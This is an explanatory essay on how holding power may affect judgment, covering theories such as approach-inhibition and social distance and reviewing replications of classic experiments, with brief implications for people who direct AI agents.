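# How holding power affects judgment, and what this implies for people who command AI

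## What power is and how it could distort judgment

The psychology of power is the study of how having or lacking control over other people affects the way a person thinks and acts. One of its main questions is whether having many people or machines to carry out a person's decisions changes how well that person decides. That person could be a prime minister, the head of a large company or, more recently, someone at a desk directing hundreds of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Mistakes by people in these positions can do much more damage than other people's, so it matters whether power also makes them less likely to doubt themselves and slower to notice when they are wrong.

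Many people already believe that power distorts the judgment of politicians and bosses. This is hard to test, partly because "power" and "overconfidence" each refer to several different things, and people can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

### Kinds of power

Social psychologists mostly define social power as asymmetric control over resources that other people value, the definition adopted in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (Tost, 2015). These resources can include money, physical safety, information, approval and affection. Personal power is the ability to get what one wants without depending on others, whether or not one controls anyone. *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* (Overbeck, 2010) describes this contrast as one between "power over" and "power to". Status is the respect and esteem that other people feel for someone,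 and authority is power that comes with a role.

A wealthy recluse who grows her own food and answers to nobody has a lot of personal power. She has hardly any social power while she stays at home and employs no one, though her money could buy her some. A prison guard has social power, since he controls whether a prisoner gets to the yard or the telephone, and he has authority, since that control comes with the job. But he has less personal power than the recluse, because somebody else writes the roster he follows, and few people admire him for his work. Fast (2011) studied roles like this, with power and no status, and hypothesized that low status feels threatening and power frees people to act on that feeling. An admired physicist has status but may be unable to make any of her colleagues do something they would rather not do. As Tost points out, her status becomes power only where somebody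 wants her approval, or the approval of people who look up to her.

A person can also have authority without the power to reward or punish. Overbeck describes a 1972 experiment by the psychologist David Kipnis, in which some participants could reward and punish their subordinates and others had only a boss's legitimate authority. The first group used harsher tactics and thought less of their subordinates.

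The sense of power is a person's own feeling of being able to influence others. The guard may have none of it when he is alone on a landing with forty angry men. Tost cites research on people who hold power but feel powerless, and notes that some people feel powerful whatever their position. This distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because many use recall priming, in which participants write about a time when they had power or lacked it. Writing the essay may change how powerful they feel for a few minutes, but it doesn't give them control over anything.

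Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, tested whether social power (control over others) comes with personal power (freedom from others' control). They studied 298 students and pooled the results with three earlier samples totalling 498 people. Participants recalled an episode in which they controlled others, did not control others, were free of other people's control, or were under it. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had had. Episodes of controlling others felt 0.70 standard deviations less autonomous than episodes of being free of control, and only 0.15 standard deviations more autonomous than episodes of controlling nobody. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference ran from −0.47 to 0.77, so there could be a fair-sized effect in either direction. These are memories, mostly from students, so they are weak evidence about cabinet ministers,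 but they are a reason not to treat influence and independence as the same thing.

Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, object to defining power as control of resources, because a charismatic leader can move followers who expect no reward. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Tost answers that charm and argument can persuade people, but that making them comply when persuasion has failed always takes control over something they want. The disagreement is partly about words, and both definitions are about getting one's way with other people.

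That leaves out something important, which we can call amplified means. These are staff, money, weapons or machines that give one person's decision much larger effects than that person could produce alone. Staff can refuse orders. On a view that Overbeck traces to John Locke, a ruler has power only while the subjects consent to it, and an official who stops behaving as the role demands can find that nobody carries out the orders. Machines do not give or withdraw consent in this way, so someone with very capable machines could have enormous amplified means and plenty of personal power while controlling no other person. Overbeck says that most psychological work on power concerns social power, so applying it to such a person is an extrapolation.

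### Three forms of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the research on overconfidence and found that psychologists had been using the word for three different errors.

- **Overestimation** is rating one's own performance too high. A student believes he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, and he got three.
- **Overplacement** is rating oneself too high against others. A student believes her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
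- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Asked for the length of the Nile, a person gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. Over many such questions her ranges should catch the truth nine times in ten. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, people's ranges catch it less than half the time.

About 64% of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found looked at overestimation, 31% at overprecision and only 5% at overplacement, though other research on overplacement uses the name "better-than-average". Moore and Healy argue that the three errors can't all have the same psychological cause, contrary to what researchers have often assumed, because overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse.

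Their explanation needs no vanity. After a quiz, people have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how everyone else did. Where information is poor, a sensible person leans on what she expected beforehand. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − w) × (impression after the quiz)

People give their earlier expectation more weight, w, when they estimate other people's scores than when they estimate their own. Suppose a student expected everyone to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz was hard and everyone scored 2. Her impression of her own paper is accurate. If w is one third for herself and two thirds for the others, she guesses 3 for herself and 4 for them. She overestimates her own score by a point, yet thinks she did worse than the others. If the quiz was easy and everyone scored 8, the same weights give 7 for herself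 and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her own score and thinks she did better than they did.

Presidents and chief executives often work on very hard problems, and that difficulty alone could lead them to overestimate their performance. Anyone who claims that power makes people overconfident therefore has to specify which error they mean, and has to compare people with more and less power on equally difficult tasks.

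### Three routes to less self-doubt

Suppose that powerful people really do doubt themselves less than others do. There are at least three ways this could come about.

Holding power might change an ordinary person, making her surer of herself and less attentive to other people. The best-known account of such a change in laboratory research is approach-inhibition theory, according to which power turns attention towards rewards and action. The most dramatic is "hubris syndrome", a proposed but not officially recognised personality change in people who have held great power.

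The overconfidence of powerful people might also come from selection. If a firm promotes whoever sounds most certain in meetings, its executives will be very certain people even if promotion changed none of them. Sturm and Antonakis criticise much of the fieldwork on power and corruption because it cannot rule out selection, since corrupt people may be the ones who seek power. They trace this worry to Plato, who thought power would easily corrupt people who seek it as an end in itself. Selection may not explain overconfidence, though, because there may be no stable trait to select. In a conference poster, Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence at forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks, but overprecision might be, depending on how it is measured. An organisation could still select for a confident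 manner, which is different from all three errors.

The remaining possibility is that the powerful person's mind works as it always did, but subordinates stop correcting it. They can go quiet without being threatened. Sturm and Antonakis give the example of a police officer whose presence in uniform changes how people in a bar behave. Keltner (2008) describes a "reciprocal influence" model of power, in which other people both grant power and constrain it. A leader whose subordinates have gone quiet has lost that constraint, and she might reasonably take the lack of objections as a sign that her plans are good.

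Power can make a person less open to advice, but the same behaviour can appear if she was never open to it or if her advisers soften what they tell her. From outside, the three can look identical. Suppose a minister thinks a bridge will cost £100 million, and an adviser thinks, correctly, that it will cost £160 million. Psychologists measure openness to advice by the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the adviser's estimate that a person moves after hearing the advice. A minister who moves halfway ends up at £130 million. If office has changed her and she now moves only a tenth of the way, she ends up at £106 million. A minister who has moved only a tenth of the way since she was at school, and who rose partly because she never seemed to waver, also ends up at £106 million. A minister who still moves halfway, but whose nervous adviser says £112 million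 instead of £160 million, ends up at £106 million too, and would seem as stubborn as the other two to anyone who saw only the budgets.

Researchers therefore need evidence other than the final decision. To show that power changes people, they can assign power at random or follow the same people from before they gain it until afterwards. Random assignment removes selection, but participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see (Sturm and Antonakis think this has contaminated much of the experimental work), and power that lasts an hour may not resemble power that lasts a decade. To show selection, researchers have to measure confidence before anyone has been promoted and then see who rises. To detect silence, they can compare what subordinates tell the boss with what those subordinates believe. They can't do this in an experiment where a participant merely remembers being powerful,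 because there are no subordinates to examine.

These explanations also call for different remedies. If power changes people, it makes sense to limit how long they hold it or to make them answer for their decisions. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of approach-inhibition theory, lists accountability among the things that restrain power's effects. If the problem is selection, a term limit just brings in another person chosen the same way, so the selection process needs to change. If the problem is that advisers stay silent, the leader may not need correcting. Her advisers could write down their estimates before she gives hers, or she could hire some whose careers do not depend on her. These measures would do little for a leader who already hears accurate information and ignores it.

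More than one of these could be true of the same person, and they could reinforce each other. For example, a confident candidate might win office, hear fewer objections there, and become more confident.

### Acton and Russell

People who think that power damages judgment often reach for Lord Acton, the English Catholic historian. What he wrote, in a letter of 5 April 1887 in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, was: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Popular versions usually lose the "tends to". (Overbeck's chapter has "power corrupts", and dates it to 1865.)

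The letter is about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and historian of the papacy, had treated the medieval popes gently, and Acton would not accept that historians should judge popes and kings more favourably than other people. He thought any presumption should be against holders of power and should grow with their power. He gives the examples of Elizabeth I asking a gaoler to murder Mary and William III ordering the destruction of a clan. Acton was concerned with guilt, and a guilty ruler can still judge situations shrewdly. He also wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse. This comes close to saying both that bad people tend to gain power and that power changes them. Psychologists have since disputed even the claim that power makes people morally worse. *Power, status,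 and hierarchy* (van Kleef and Cheng, 2020) describes an argument by Fleischmann and Lammers that powerful people deliberate more about moral questions and hold more to principles, with results that can be good or bad.

Bertrand Russell wrote more directly about judgment in the chapter on John Dewey in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945). Dewey, an American philosopher, wanted to assess beliefs by their effects instead of by whether they matched the facts. Russell replied that a person with enough power can arrange the effects. Someone who disliked the belief that Caesar crossed the Rubicon could, with enough skill, set up a society in which denying it worked out better. Russell thought people had stayed humble partly because they believed that truth depends on facts largely outside human control. Without that check, he thought, they were on the way to a kind of madness, the "intoxication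 of power," which he called the greatest danger of the time.

He connected it with machines as much as with government. He thought the unwillingness to admit stubborn facts went with the hopefulness that machine production and control over nature had produced. Dewey was annoyed by this, and compared it to explaining Russell's philosophy by the interests of the English landed aristocracy. Russell was diagnosing a culture and its philosophers, and offered no observations of how particular people judge before and after they gain power. But he saw that technical power and power over people are hard to separate. In another passage of the book, which The Frailest Thing's *A Form of Madness* reproduces, he wrote that modern technique gave people a sense of power, but that they hold this power only collectively. An average person wrecked on a desert island, he says, could have achieved more in the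 seventeenth century than in the twentieth. Using the technique requires large numbers of people organised under a single direction, and those at the head of these organisations can, within limits, use it for whatever purpose they like.

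## Theories of what power does to the mind

Acton and Russell thought that power harms the people who hold it, but neither explained how this would happen in a person's mind. Psychologists have since proposed several explanations. Most imply that powerful people will often pay less attention to others, but for different reasons, so the explanations differ on when this will happen and what might prevent it.

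### Approach and inhibition

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed approach-inhibition theory in 2003. Guinote (2016), in *How Power Affects People*, calls it the dominant theory in the field over the following decade. The theory starts from the premise that people who control money, jobs or praise can get more of what they want, and fewer people can punish them or stand in their way. People without that control have to worry about what those who have it might do to them.

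The neuropsychologist Jeffrey Gray described two motivational systems in the brain. The behavioural approach system responds to possible rewards and moves a person towards them. The behavioural inhibition system works like an alarm, interrupting what a person is doing and making the person anxious and watchful. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson built on Gray's work, claiming that having power activates the approach system and lacking it activates the inhibition system.

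They drew twelve propositions from this, ten of them in pairs. They predicted that powerful people would feel and show more positive emotion, and powerless people more negative emotion. Powerful people would notice rewards, while powerless people would notice threats and punishments. Powerful people would tend to see others as means to their own ends, and powerless people would tend to see themselves as means to other people's. Powerful people would judge others quickly and automatically, while powerless people would think about them more deliberately. Powerful people would go after what they want, and powerless people would hold back. The last two propositions predicted that powerful people's social behaviour would be more consistent and more often inappropriate.

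Suppose a hospital director and a junior doctor are considering a plan for a new ward. If the theory is right, the director mostly thinks about the patients it would treat and the credit the hospital would get, and the junior doctor mostly thinks about the night shifts nobody is available to work. The director will be keener on the plan even if both know the same facts.

Some parts of this theory have held up better than others. Guinote reports a good deal of evidence that power makes people readier to act, but mixed evidence that it makes them feel better. Yin and Smith (2020), in *Power and cognitive functioning*, dispute the claim that power makes thinking more automatic. Researchers had mostly inferred this from powerful people's use of mental shortcuts, but people can choose shortcuts deliberately. When one experiment separated the two kinds of thinking, power increased deliberate control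 and had no effect on automatic thinking. Yin and Smith argue that power improves people's ability to ignore distractions, hold information in mind and switch between tasks, though Smith helped create a rival theory and so is not neutral. If they are right, a minister who misreads his officials may be concentrating hard on something else rather than thinking lazily.

### Distance from subordinates

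The rival theory, Joe Magee and Pamela Smith's social distance theory of power (2013), starts with dependence. An employee usually needs her manager's goodwill more than he needs hers, so she has more reason to study his moods than he has to study hers. As a result, he feels more distant from her than she does from him, which makes him less motivated to work out what she thinks or to let her change his mind.

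Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) tested the first step through a series of experiments in *Power Increases Social Distance*. They found that power made people feel more distant from others by making them feel self-sufficient, but only when the power seemed legitimate. *Power, Distress, and Compassion* gives some support to the next step. In that study, people told each other about painful experiences, and listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. They read the emotions well enough, so the reason appears to be that they were less interested in forming a connection. But the researchers had derived their hypothesis from approach-inhibition theory, so the result supports both theories.

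*Not so lonely at the top* points out that this distance applies only to the people over whom someone has power. A chief executive might feel distant from her staff but as close as ever to her sister.

Magee and Smith also thought that distance makes powerful people think more abstractly. They drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about anything that seems far from them in time, space, likelihood or social terms. For example, someone planning to move house next year thinks about a fresh start, but a week before the move they think about packing. Similarly, a manager might think of a reorganisation as "becoming more efficient", while his employees think about who will lose their desk. Yin and Smith suggest that this abstraction helps powerful people concentrate, because someone who has picked out the main point knows what to ignore.

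### The failed replications of construal level theory

Construal level theory is now in serious doubt, although hundreds of published experiments support it. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with two and a half times as many participants as the originals, 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, significantly smaller than in the original studies.

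*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory's central claim on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between an abstract and a concrete description of everyday actions. For locking a door, the choices were "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock". The theory predicts that people will choose more abstract descriptions for more distant actions. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space 0.04, compared with 0.55. Likelihood had an effect of 0.03.

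The result for social distance matters most for Magee and Smith, and it was the opposite of what their theory predicts. People described the actions of socially distant others less abstractly, by 0.27 standard deviations. This was probably an artefact, because the abstract and concrete descriptions also differed in how positive they sounded. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for that, the effect was 0.006, effectively zero. They had found no suitable earlier study of social distance to copy, so they adapted the design of the other two. The result therefore tests the theory but doesn't show that any particular earlier result was wrong.

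*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending construal level theory, criticises the study by Calderon and colleagues for including inattentive participants, for poor translations and for weak or confusing ways of making things seem distant. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that do find an effect of distance in time, but this offers little support for a theory about bosses and subordinates.

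Social distance theory relies on construal level theory to explain why powerful people think more abstractly. That explanation now has very little support, and the same is true of anything the theory derives from abstract thinking, such as better concentration. The theory's claim that independence makes powerful people feel distant, and less interested in what their subordinates think, does not depend on construal level theory.

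Power could still make people think more abstractly for some other reason. Drawing on approach-inhibition theory, Yin and Smith suggest that a powerless person can't safely ignore details, because whoever is in charge may suddenly decide that one of them is important. They suggest that researchers could tell the two explanations apart by making powerless people feel either safer or more distant from their colleagues, and seeing which change helps them concentrate.

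### Goals

Ana Guinote, a psychologist at University College London, thinks that power makes people pursue whatever goal is active at the time with more energy and focus. The goal may come from their job, personality or current task. Guinote agrees that power activates the approach system, but denies that powerful people are mainly after pleasure. She distinguishes wanting something and working for it from enjoying it.

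In one of her examples, monkeys had similar dopamine levels when housed alone, but when researchers put them in groups, those that became dominant developed higher levels. Dopamine is closely involved in motivation, so this fits the idea that rank activates the approach system. But when the monkeys could give themselves cocaine, the subordinates took more than the dominant ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that high rank makes an animal seek rewards in general.

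Guinote argues that powerful people neglect others who are irrelevant to their goals. She cites a survey in which business managers in 15 countries consistently ranked business growth as their first goal. A manager with that goal may overlook an employee's exhaustion but immediately notice a missed deadline. If the manager's goal became keeping staff from leaving, she should start to notice the exhaustion too. Guinote therefore expects powerful people's behavior to vary more between situations, whereas Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson expected it to be more consistent.

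This account can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. If a powerful person listens, we can say she had a goal that involved listening, and if she doesn't, we can say she had some other goal. Researchers can test the account only if they set or measure the goal before they look at the behaviour.

### Character

Perhaps power only lets people stop hiding what they are like, and doesn't change them much. Sturm and Antonakis distinguish power that changes the holder from power that frees the holder to express himself. An employee who finds other people's opinions tedious has to look interested in meetings, but he can leave once he becomes the boss.

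Some evidence supports this. In work that Guinote reviews, people who saw relationships as an exchange of favours acted more selfishly when they had power, while people who felt responsible for others' needs became more generous. Other researchers found a similar pattern depending on how much people cared about being moral.

Guinote thinks character explains only part of what powerful people do. She points out that decades of research on leaders' personality traits have not satisfactorily explained how leaders behave. She thinks power amplifies whatever part of the self is active, which is often a lasting trait but can also be a passing mood or a response to current demands.

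### What each theory predicts

The table gives predictions for the three kinds of judgment. Not all the theorists spelled out their predictions, so some are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Theory | Seeing other viewpoints | Taking risks | Using advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach-inhibition | Worse, because powerful people judge others quickly and by their usefulness | More, because they notice rewards more than threats | Less, because they act on their first judgment |
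| Social distance | Worse for people under their power, because they depend on them less | No direct prediction. Possibly more, if abstract thinking hides practical obstacles | Less, at least when it comes from subordinates |
| Goal pursuit | Worse when other people don't matter to the goal, and as good or better when they do | More when the goal calls for it | Less, unless the advice clearly serves the goal |
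| Character | Better in considerate people and worse in selfish ones | More in bold people, but not in cautious ones | Less in people who never wanted it |

The first two theories make similar predictions in most of the table, so evidence that powerful people ignore advice would not favour either one. They disagree about how close powerful people feel to others. According to Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness*, the researcher Rutter reasoned that approach-inhibition theory implies that powerful people feel more similar to others, and social distance theory implies the reverse. Rutter's results favoured closeness, while those of Lammers and colleagues favoured distance. But Rutter measured people's general sense of power, and sociable people may feel both powerful and close to others. Unless the volunteers also had power over the people they were rating, the result does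 not directly test social distance theory.

To test whether power reveals character, researchers need to measure the spread of people's scores as well as the average. Suppose three people score 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 for concern for others, and then gain power. If power reveals character, their scores might become 1, 5 and 9, with the average unchanged. If power creates distance, each score might fall by one point, to 2, 4 and 6. A study that reported only averages would find no effect in the first case, even though the person who started with the least concern for others now had much less.

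To separate distance from goals, an experiment would have to give both powerful and powerless participants the task of looking after a team. If Guinote is right, the powerful participants should pay at least as much attention to their teammates as the powerless ones do, whereas Magee and Smith would expect them to pay less because they still depend less on the others. In one experiment that Guinote cites, simulated bosses paid more attention to subordinates when the organisation was centred on people than when it was centred on products. That fits her theory, but Yin and Smith cite the same work as evidence that power makes thinking more flexible, so it has not settled the matter.

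### The power paradox

Keltner also describes a "power paradox", in which the behaviour that gains people power disappears once they have it. In *Why Leaders Must Give Away Power in Order to Keep Influence*, Keltner (2016) argues that people gain power through empathy, fairness, generosity and other behaviour that helps those around them. Once in power, they become impulsive and selfish, which leads to their fall. His book on the subject contains twenty "principles of power", but according to the Berkeley Science Review (2017), two of them make up the main argument: groups give status and esteem to people who advance the greater good, and power then weakens empathy and moral feeling.

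The argument about how people gain power is partly evolutionary. In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) point out that among humans and other higher primates, weaker group members can ally against a stronger one. A bully therefore can't hold power by strength alone, so power should go to those who serve the group's interests. In *The Power Paradox* (2016), an interview with David Van Nuys, Keltner said that some 70 or 80 studies of groups generally support this. Van Nuys brought up research in which the highest-status teenagers were domineering and did not have the most friends. Keltner answered that measures of dominance may partly capture sociability, and that high school may reward domineering behaviour more than other places do.

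The main test that Keltner and colleagues describe followed new hierarchies in a fraternity, a sorority and a student residence. They predicted that students who described themselves as extraverted would get higher ratings from their peers for influence, prominence and respect, and this held in the fraternity and sorority. But extraversion includes being assertive and energetic, and people can be both without having much concern for others. Guinote concludes that dominance is the trait that best predicts who rises, partly because dominant people seem competent even when they aren't. She also cites a pooled analysis in which leadership correlated at 0.27 with intelligence and 0.60 with appearing intelligent. She says that being empathetic and a good listener helps too, so Keltner may be partly right.

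The ratings also measured something closer to status than to social power. Students in a residence may admire one another, but they rarely control one another's income or career. Even if it were clear that generous students win respect, we could infer little from that about how people come to run companies or governments.

Each part of the paradox needs its own kind of evidence. As with confidence, researchers can test who gains power by measuring people beforehand, and they can use random assignment or before-and-after comparisons to test whether power then reduces concern for others. Random assignment can't test the whole paradox, because participants get their power from an experimenter rather than earning it by being kind. To test the last part, the loss of power, researchers would have to follow powerful people for years and see whether those who lost the most concern for others also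 lost their positions sooner.

Comparing bosses with subordinates at a single moment can't show that the bosses lost any qualities after gaining power, because they may have differed from their subordinates beforehand. Keltner's list of the effects of power also includes findings about people of higher social class. But a person can inherit wealth without ever having won anyone's respect, so selfishness among the rich doesn't show that they once had the qualities that win respect and then lost them.

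## Experiments on seeing other people's point of view

The theories mostly predict that powerful people will be worse at seeing other viewpoints, at least when the other people don't matter to their goals. The best-known evidence is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006), which reports four experiments and a correlational study. The researchers primed participants to feel more or less powerful, then tested whether they considered how something looked to another person and what that person knew and felt. They concluded that power goes with a weaker tendency to understand how others see, think and feel. Other researchers have since repeated two of the experiments.

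### Drawing an E on the forehead

In the first experiment, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or draw it so that the other person could read it. Galinsky and colleagues took the first, self-oriented E as a sign that the participant had not spontaneously considered anyone else's view. Useem (2017), a journalist, wrote in *The Atlantic* that people who felt powerful were three times more likely to draw the self-oriented E.

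This task measures what people do when nobody has asked them to think about a viewer. Most adults could work out which way the letter should face if they were told that someone had to read it, so a backwards E is evidence of a person's inclination more than her ability. The result also came from comparing people primed with high power to people primed with low power, so it can't show whether feeling powerful makes people less considerate than usual or feeling powerless makes them more so.

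Robert Calin-Jageman and Lauren Kasprzyk of Dominican University repeated the experiment in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. They reported the results in a 2017 conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. Of the three samples, only the online American one leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

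The odds here are the share of a group who draw the E facing themselves, divided by the share who don't. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a value of 1 means that power made no difference. The poster's abstract leaves out which group's odds go on top. Suppose 20% of low-power people draw the E facing themselves, which gives odds of 0.25. The interval then means that between 12% and 25% of high-power people would do the same if their group's odds go on top, or between 16% and 31% if they go underneath.

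If power tripled the rate, the figure would be 60%, far outside both ranges. This conclusion doesn't depend on my assumed starting rate of 20%, because tripling a probability always more than triples the odds, and the interval excludes an increase that large whichever way the ratio is expressed. The interval does allow a modest effect, which could be a fall of several points or a rise from 20% to 25%, or even to 31%. Such a rise could still matter if it applied to everyone who runs a department. The in-person version, which followed the original most closely, also showed no trend in the predicted direction, which counts against blaming the online adaptations for the weak result.

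### Guessing how someone will read an email

Experiment 2a tested whether people remember that others lack their private knowledge. Forty-two undergraduates wrote about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. After two unrelated tasks, they read a story in which they and a colleague had a bad meal at a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." Participants knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to tell. Participants then rated how sincere the friend would think the message was.

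The high-power group gave an average rating of 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84, meaning that the students who felt powerful were more likely to assume the friend would detect the sarcasm. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, but with so few students the 95% interval ran from 0.12, a negligible effect, to 1.41, a very large one. In Experiment 2b, high-power participants also made less allowance for what other people didn't know.

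*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated Experiment 2a with 2,969 people, including students from 20 participant pools in the United States and Canada and an online sample. The averages were 3.75 for high power and 3.80 for low power. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so even the upper end is about an eighth of the original estimate.

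One possible defence of the original is that the email task was one of ten in a session, so bored students might not have taken the essay seriously. But the same participants showed a large Stroop effect (they were slower to identify a word's colour when the word named a different one), so they were paying some attention. Those who wrote longer essays about power also didn't show a reliably larger effect on the email task. Ebersole and colleagues had asked the original researchers for advice on the design, and thank Galinsky and his co-author Ena Inesi for it.

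The high-power students in 2006 gave almost the same average rating as both groups in the replication. Only the 2006 low-power group, presumably about twenty students, stood out. The replication tested different students at a different time, so this comparison is weak evidence, but the 2006 result looks more like a fluke in a small group than like power making people self-absorbed.

FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 2006 paper, *Many Labs 3*, and marks it as failed. That is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the whole paper failed to replicate, when *Many Labs 3* repeated only the email experiment. The evidence against the email result is very strong. The evidence on the E experiment is much less precise, and neither replication tested whether power makes people worse at reading emotions.

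### Motor resonance

Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi (2014) looked for an effect of power in the brain. When people watch someone else move, the parts of the brain they would use to make the same movement tend to become more excitable. Researchers call this motor resonance, and many think it helps people understand one another.

*Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019) explains how to measure a person's response to someone else's movement. An experimenter holds a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls the hand and delivers a brief pulse, which makes a muscle at the base of the thumb twitch. Electrodes on the skin record the size of the twitch. The pulse always has the same strength, so a bigger twitch means this part of the brain was more excitable when the pulse arrived.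 The experimenter first does this while the participant looks at a plain cross, and then while she watches a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. If her twitches are 20% bigger during the video, her measured response to the movement is 20%.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* reports that researchers in the 2014 study randomly assigned people to write about having power over someone, someone having power over them, or the previous day. The participants then watched the ball-squeezing video. Those who had written about having power showed smaller responses than those who had written about lacking it.

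The groups were small, and The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reported a recommendation to repeat the experiment with more people. Farwaha and Obhi based the size of their own study on earlier experiments of this kind, including the 2014 one, and on an effect of 1.19 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that large takes only about a dozen people per group. But if the true effect is much smaller, experiments of that size will usually miss it, and those that do detect it will overestimate its size.

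Farwaha and Obhi's study has the same problem. They recruited 38 students and compared "leaders", who had more followers on Instagram than accounts they followed, with "followers", who had fewer. After they dropped people with unclear or extreme readings, 13 leaders and 14 followers remained. The followers' twitches grew by an average of 13.9% during the video, and the leaders' shrank by 26.2%. The researchers didn't assign students to the two groups, so other differences between them could explain the result. Farwaha and Obhi also point out that they didn't record from a second muscle that plays no part in the squeeze. Without that recording, they couldn't show that the response was specific to the movement on the screen, which a strict definition of motor resonance requires.

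If power weakens this response, we might expect powerful people to copy others less. Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, ran five experiments on copying. Participants pressed a key with the index finger when they saw a "1" and with the middle finger when they saw a "2", while a hand on the screen moved either the same finger or the other one. People are usually faster when the fingers match, and the size of that advantage measures how strongly they imitate without meaning to. Three of the experiments varied status, one gave participants power over the people on the screen or took it away, and one used essays about being powerful or powerless. Neither status nor power changed imitation in any of them, and in all five a statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect. These experiments measured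 reaction times rather than muscle twitches, so they aren't a replication of the 2014 study. Still, Farmer and colleagues describe motor resonance as a possible mechanism for mimicry, and they found no sign that power affected it.

It's also unclear how a person's response to watching a hand squeeze a ball relates to empathy. In *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans*, 35 people watched several kinds of hand movement. Motor resonance appeared when the hand reached to grasp another person, and it was stronger in people who scored higher on emotional empathy, so the measure may well capture something social. But it didn't appear when the hand grasped an object, which is much closer to what Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi showed their participants.

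### Why this is not brain damage

Journalists made much larger claims. KMUW's *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013) introduced Obhi's explanation as "Power fundamentally changes how the brain operates." The Varsity's headline was about being richer, though the participants had written about memories of power. Useem's article was titled "Power Causes Brain Damage".

In the article, Useem says that the students' brains were not structurally damaged and that the effect would presumably wear off once they stopped feeling powerful. He speculates that years of praise from analysts and board members might cause longer-lasting changes in how the brain functions. In *Power Doesn't Cause Brain Damage*, Neuroskeptic (2018) replies that the studies show changes lasting about an hour at most. The effects might become chronic in people who hold power for years, but they could just as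 plausibly fade as people got used to power. Neuroskeptic also doubts that power priming works reliably, and adds that powerful people may behave badly simply because they can get away with it.

Any change in what a person is paying attention to will show up somewhere in the brain, so a measured change isn't necessarily damage. Obhi told Howard Kaplan, a magazine editor, in 2019 that a person's relative power can rise or fall within minutes. In his example, a middle manager is the least powerful person in a meeting with her boss, then the most powerful when she walks into another room to join her team. If her brain responds differently in the two rooms, it is adjusting to her situation, since damaged tissue wouldn't recover that quickly. Inzlicht told The Varsity that everyone has the mental apparatus for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. So two of the three researchers behind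 the study describe something that people could change.

### Reading emotions

Galinsky and colleagues' Experiment 3 tested more directly whether powerful people understand others, by having participants judge emotional expressions. People primed with high power were less accurate than a control group, so the result can't be explained by powerless people being unusually attentive.

Uskul, Paulmann and Weick (2016), in *Social power and recognition of emotional prosody*, found something similar with tone of voice. In one correlational study and one experiment, people with high power recognized emotion in speech less accurately than people with low power. Both studies again compared high power with low power, so they don't show whether the high-power group was unusually bad at this or the low-power group unusually good.

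*Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, reviews this research more widely. It describes several reasons to expect powerful people to read others less accurately. For instance, a boss with forty subordinates can't attend closely to each of them. There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A boss who wants to keep his job has some reason to learn what people feel, and leaders who read emotions well have more satisfied subordinates. Reading people well may also help someone gain power. This would again be a selection effect, but one that fills senior positions with people who understand others better than average.

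The review summarises a meta-analysis that pooled studies of several kinds of high position, including power created by priming or role play, rank in an organisation, social class and a dominant personality. Overall, people in higher positions were neither better nor worse at judging what others were like or what they felt. But they were better at remembering information about others, and people of higher social class judged others more accurately. The memory result held when experimenters had assigned the positions, so selection can't explain it. The main contrary evidence came from face-to-face studies in which people assigned to the higher position judged others less accurately, but problems with the methods put this result in doubt.

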